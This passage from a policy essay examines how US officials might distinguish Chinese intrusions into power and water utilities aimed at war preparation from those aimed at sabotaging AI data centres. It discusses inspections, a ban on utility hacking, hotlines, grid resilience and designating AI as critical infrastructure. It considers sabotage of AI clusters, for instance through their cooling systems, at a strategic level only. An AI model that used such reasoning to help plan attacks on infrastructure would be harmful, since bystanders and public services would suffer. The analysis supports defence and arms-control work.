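An escalation ladder that ruled out attacks on shared power plants would be more useful. A state that kept to it would have to sabotage an AI cluster through the cluster's own cooling system or the developer's software, so investigators could treat a foothold in the public grid as spying, preparation for war or a breach of the agreement. But neither government could verify that the other was keeping its promise during a covert campaign, and there is no public sign that Washington and Beijing have discussed such a ladder. Hendrycks and colleagues class preparing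 cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" technical problem, but they consider defining thresholds and signalling intent to be harder, "wicked" problems.

Inspections would give a rival better evidence than a promise. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries allowed unarmed flights over their territory to show they were not hiding missile deployments. They suggest that AI systems could inspect a data centre's code and report only whether it was building a dangerous new model, which would protect the owner's secrets.

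Inspections of AI clusters would change the probabilities that investigators start with, though not what a utility finds in its network. If Chinese inspectors had just confirmed that a cluster was only running consumer chatbots, Beijing would have little reason to sabotage it, and a foothold in a nearby utility would more likely be for war or spying. If they had found something alarming, AI sabotage would become more likely.

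The authors admit that AI inspection is still speculative. Human inspectors who visited a site could learn where its pumps and switchgear are, which a saboteur would need to know. The politics are also unpromising. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, saying that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

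### Putting power and water off limits

Governments could also ban hacking into civilian utilities, whatever the purpose. In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on voluntary rules for peacetime. One is that a state should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure or stop it from serving the public. That rule covers harm, so hackers who break into a water plant's computers but leave its pumps alone have arguably not violated it.

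*Cyber Redlines and China* (Vish, 2026) urged Washington to stop tolerating hackers' access to systems that have no espionage value and could only be useful for harming civilians. The Institute for Security and Technology published the op-ed in May, as President Trump met President Xi in Beijing. Under the proposal, the United States would not have to show what the hackers intended, because "mere presence is enough". Officials could then object to a foothold in a water plant without first deciding whether it was for a war or for AI sabotage.

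If China complied, footholds in water plants and small power companies would become rare. Hackers interested in AI would have to target developers and data centres directly, which the ban wouldn't cover because they hold plenty of information worth stealing. Hackers who ignored the ban would leave the same ambiguous evidence as they do now, but Washington would have clearer grounds to complain.

However, the "no espionage value" test is hard to apply. Maps of a power company's lines are useful to a spy, especially if the company supplies an air base. China would also ask whether the ban applied to American hackers, given reports that the Pentagon wants to use AI to survey Chinese power grids. Vish does not propose that the United States give up such access.

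The ban would also need enforcing. Vish suggests penalties that Washington could easily turn on and off, such as blocking more Chinese goods under the law against Uyghur forced labour, or intercepting sanctioned oil bound for China. Vish concedes that the United States has failed at this before. In 2021 President Biden threatened Russia with countermeasures if it kept sheltering ransomware gangs. By early 2022 Russia's invasion of Ukraine had taken priority, and by 2023 ransomware attacks on American infrastructure had surged again.

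Trade could make hacking a lower priority in the same way. Sabin's *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* describes China as the rival with the most economic leverage over the United States, which makes the administration less inclined to prioritise striking back at its hackers. CNAS's *The Cost of Silence on China's Cyber Aggression* (2025) criticised Trump for appearing to say nothing about hacking when he met Xi in autumn 2025. Two weeks earlier, news reports had revealed that China-backed hackers had spent a long time inside the systems of F5, a security company that supplies US government agencies.

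The 2026 meetings between Trump and Xi did not produce the warning that Vish wanted, at least in public. In May they set up boards on trade and investment, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In September, in Washington, they started a dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) says they left Taiwan and their technological rivalry unresolved. In November they met again in China, joined by Vladimir Putin. Scripps News' *Trump, Xi and Putin announce agreements after historic meeting in China* (2026) reported agreements on energy and nuclear risks. None of these reported outcomes puts power or water off limits, although Trump may have raised the subject privately.

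### Hotlines and messages about purpose

The September agreement included a form of crisis hotline. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The 2015 deal, in which President Obama and Xi promised not to support hacking for commercial secrets, also included a hotline, along with two high-level working groups, according to Observer Research Foundation's *The US-China Cyber Agreement*.

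A hotline lets one government question the other within hours of finding an intrusion, before its own officials have settled on an explanation. But the rival's answer is still an unverified claim. The Chinese official who takes the call might not know what the hackers are doing, and would have good reason not to admit it.

It's also unclear which hotline would handle the problem. American negotiators had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but Stan notes that the White House's fact sheet on the September deal doesn't define an incident. If Chinese hackers got into a utility that supplied both a cluster and an air base, officials might use the AI channel, the military one or neither.

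A hotline would be more useful for passing on facts that the other side can check. If a newly discovered software flaw led American utilities to change their passwords in the same week, Washington could tell Beijing about the flaw to show that it was not preparing for war. Chinese engineers could then confirm that the software's maker had published a fix.

A state could also send a message about its own hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage AI projects to be common knowledge, which would require some message like this. A defender could not tell from a general threat, such as "we can stop your AI projects", which footholds were meant for sabotaging AI. The warning reported from Geneva in 2024 was also general. If China named the network, the Americans could tell, but they would then remove the hackers from it. They would also have reason to wonder which other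 networks China had left out.

A state has less to lose by being specific after an attack, because the attack will lead the victim to look for the foothold anyway. A state that had just cut off a cluster could tell Washington privately that it had done so to stop the AI project and would go no further. It would give up its deniability, and Washington might not believe it, especially during a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan.

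### Making a wrong guess less costly

Governments can also prepare so that misreading an intrusion does less harm. In the earlier example, where a miss did 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, precautions made sense once the probability of war passed about 5%. Officials might then take emergency steps on weak evidence, including some that would alarm Beijing. If better preparation had reduced the harm from a miss to four times that of a false alarm, the threshold would rise to 20%, and officials could wait for more evidence.

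Searching for intruders and evicting them is useful regardless of why they wanted access. It can also show how widely they have spread, if investigators search ports and water plants as well as the utilities near AI clusters.

Geller (2026) reports in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan* that CISA has committed to a more active defence of infrastructure. According to S&P Global, the White House is also using advanced AI models to find software flaws and tell defenders which to fix first, through Gold Eagle, a clearing house it announced in July. Fixing a flaw closes a way in but does not remove hackers who already have an administrator's password.

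CISA may not have enough people for a much larger hunt. It lost about a third of its staff in the first year of the Trump administration. In September, *CISA head says agency must change quickly* (Smalley, 2026) reported that about 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances and that the homeland security secretary had promised to refill about 600 jobs. In November, *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reported that the agency had cut back its help to infrastructure operators.

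Utilities can also prepare to work without their computers, so that they can restore power without first knowing whether a saboteur or a bad update caused the outage. After the 2015 blackout in Ukraine, crews drove to substations and switched the power back on by hand within hours. This works only if a utility has kept enough trained staff and the equipment still has manual controls. After the outages of November 2026, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, made a broader case for resilience. He was concerned that the rush to deal with flaws found by AI might have overshadowed the need to withstand all kinds of failure (Starks, 2026, *Cyberattack or no, parade of tech outages highlight need for resilient systems*).

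Spare transformers would shorten the longest outages. American utilities already share some spares, but a transformer built for one substation may not fit another. Making designs more standard would help, but utilities would still have to buy expensive equipment that might sit unused for decades.

Some of these measures work against MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even rumours of a heavily fortified data centre could make a rival fear a bid for dominance. Spare transformers for the public grid should cause less alarm because they mainly benefit households and hospitals, although they would also shorten an outage at an AI cluster powered by the grid.

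### Should AI count as critical infrastructure?

US law defines critical infrastructure as systems so vital that losing them would debilitate the country's security, economy, or public health or safety. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that each of the 16 official sectors, which include energy and water, has a lead federal agency, and that much depends on whether private owners are willing to cooperate. AI is not one of the 16, and the American Security Project pointed out in June 2026 that no federal agency is responsible for leading the response when someone targets a data centre.

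*The Invisible Backbone*, an August 2026 report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls on the president to make AI its own critical infrastructure sector. The group wants CISA to lead the sector, according to CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*. Designation would give AI companies access to federal services that are often free, including help after an attack and intelligence about hackers.

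Mapping which substations and pipelines supply which AI clusters would help most in telling the two purposes apart. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists asset mapping among the things the sector now lacks. If one agency had such a map, it could compare it with the footholds that defenders had already found and see whether the hackers were concentrating on AI. It could also ask a developer whether an important training run was under way.

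The group proposes counting power lines and plants as part of the AI sector where they are an inherent part of a data centre's operation, so two agencies might claim a substation that serves both a data centre and a town. Matt Hayden, a former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that choosing a lead agency for AI would set off a bureaucratic turf war.

The president had not acted on the proposal by late November. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, found that industry groups were still pushing for designation, and cited sources who feared that companies and the police would use the designation to share information about AI's critics. The government was still reviewing the memorandum that governs the existing sectors. GAO, Congress's audit office, says CISA cannot begin new risk assessments for individual sectors until that review is finished,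 and gives an estimated completion date of March 2027 for related work on AI risks.

CISA may also be focusing less on sectors. GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure* reports that the agency is turning to "crown jewels", the systems whose failure would do the most damage. A large cluster could qualify as one without a new sector. CISA also might not be the natural leader for AI, since the White House left it out of its AI task force (Geller 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

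Designating AI as critical infrastructure could make a limited attack look like an attack on the nation. If a saboteur stopped the cooling pumps at one cluster for two days, a president who had declared AI vital to the country would find it harder to treat this as a dispute over one company's project. Washington could also accuse the saboteur of breaking the UN rule on critical infrastructure, because each country decides for itself what the term covers. An operation aimed only at AI might then provoke a response meant for an act of war.

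This objection is weak for attacks through the grid, because electricity, water and telecoms are already designated sectors. It is stronger for an attack confined to a cluster, the kind that harms the fewest bystanders. If Washington treated both kinds alike, a saboteur would have one less reason to spare the public grid.

So far, though, the label has not forced the United States to retaliate. When Volt Typhoon broke into companies in several designated sectors, the United States responded publicly by issuing warnings and cleaning hijacked routers. According to Vish, American policy is to consider force when a cyberattack amounts to an armed attack, and a two-day halt at one cluster would probably fall well short of that. The Volt Typhoon cases involved footholds rather than damage, so they are only moderately reassuring about how a president would react if someone crippled a leading AI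 project.

A less dramatic step could bring many of the same benefits. Hayden told CyberScoop that ANCHOR-CI, a programme the Department of Homeland Security introduced in July, allows CISA's director to add individual companies to existing sectors. CISA could use it to add the biggest AI developers and start mapping their power supplies, without the president having to declare that an attack on AI is an attack on the country.
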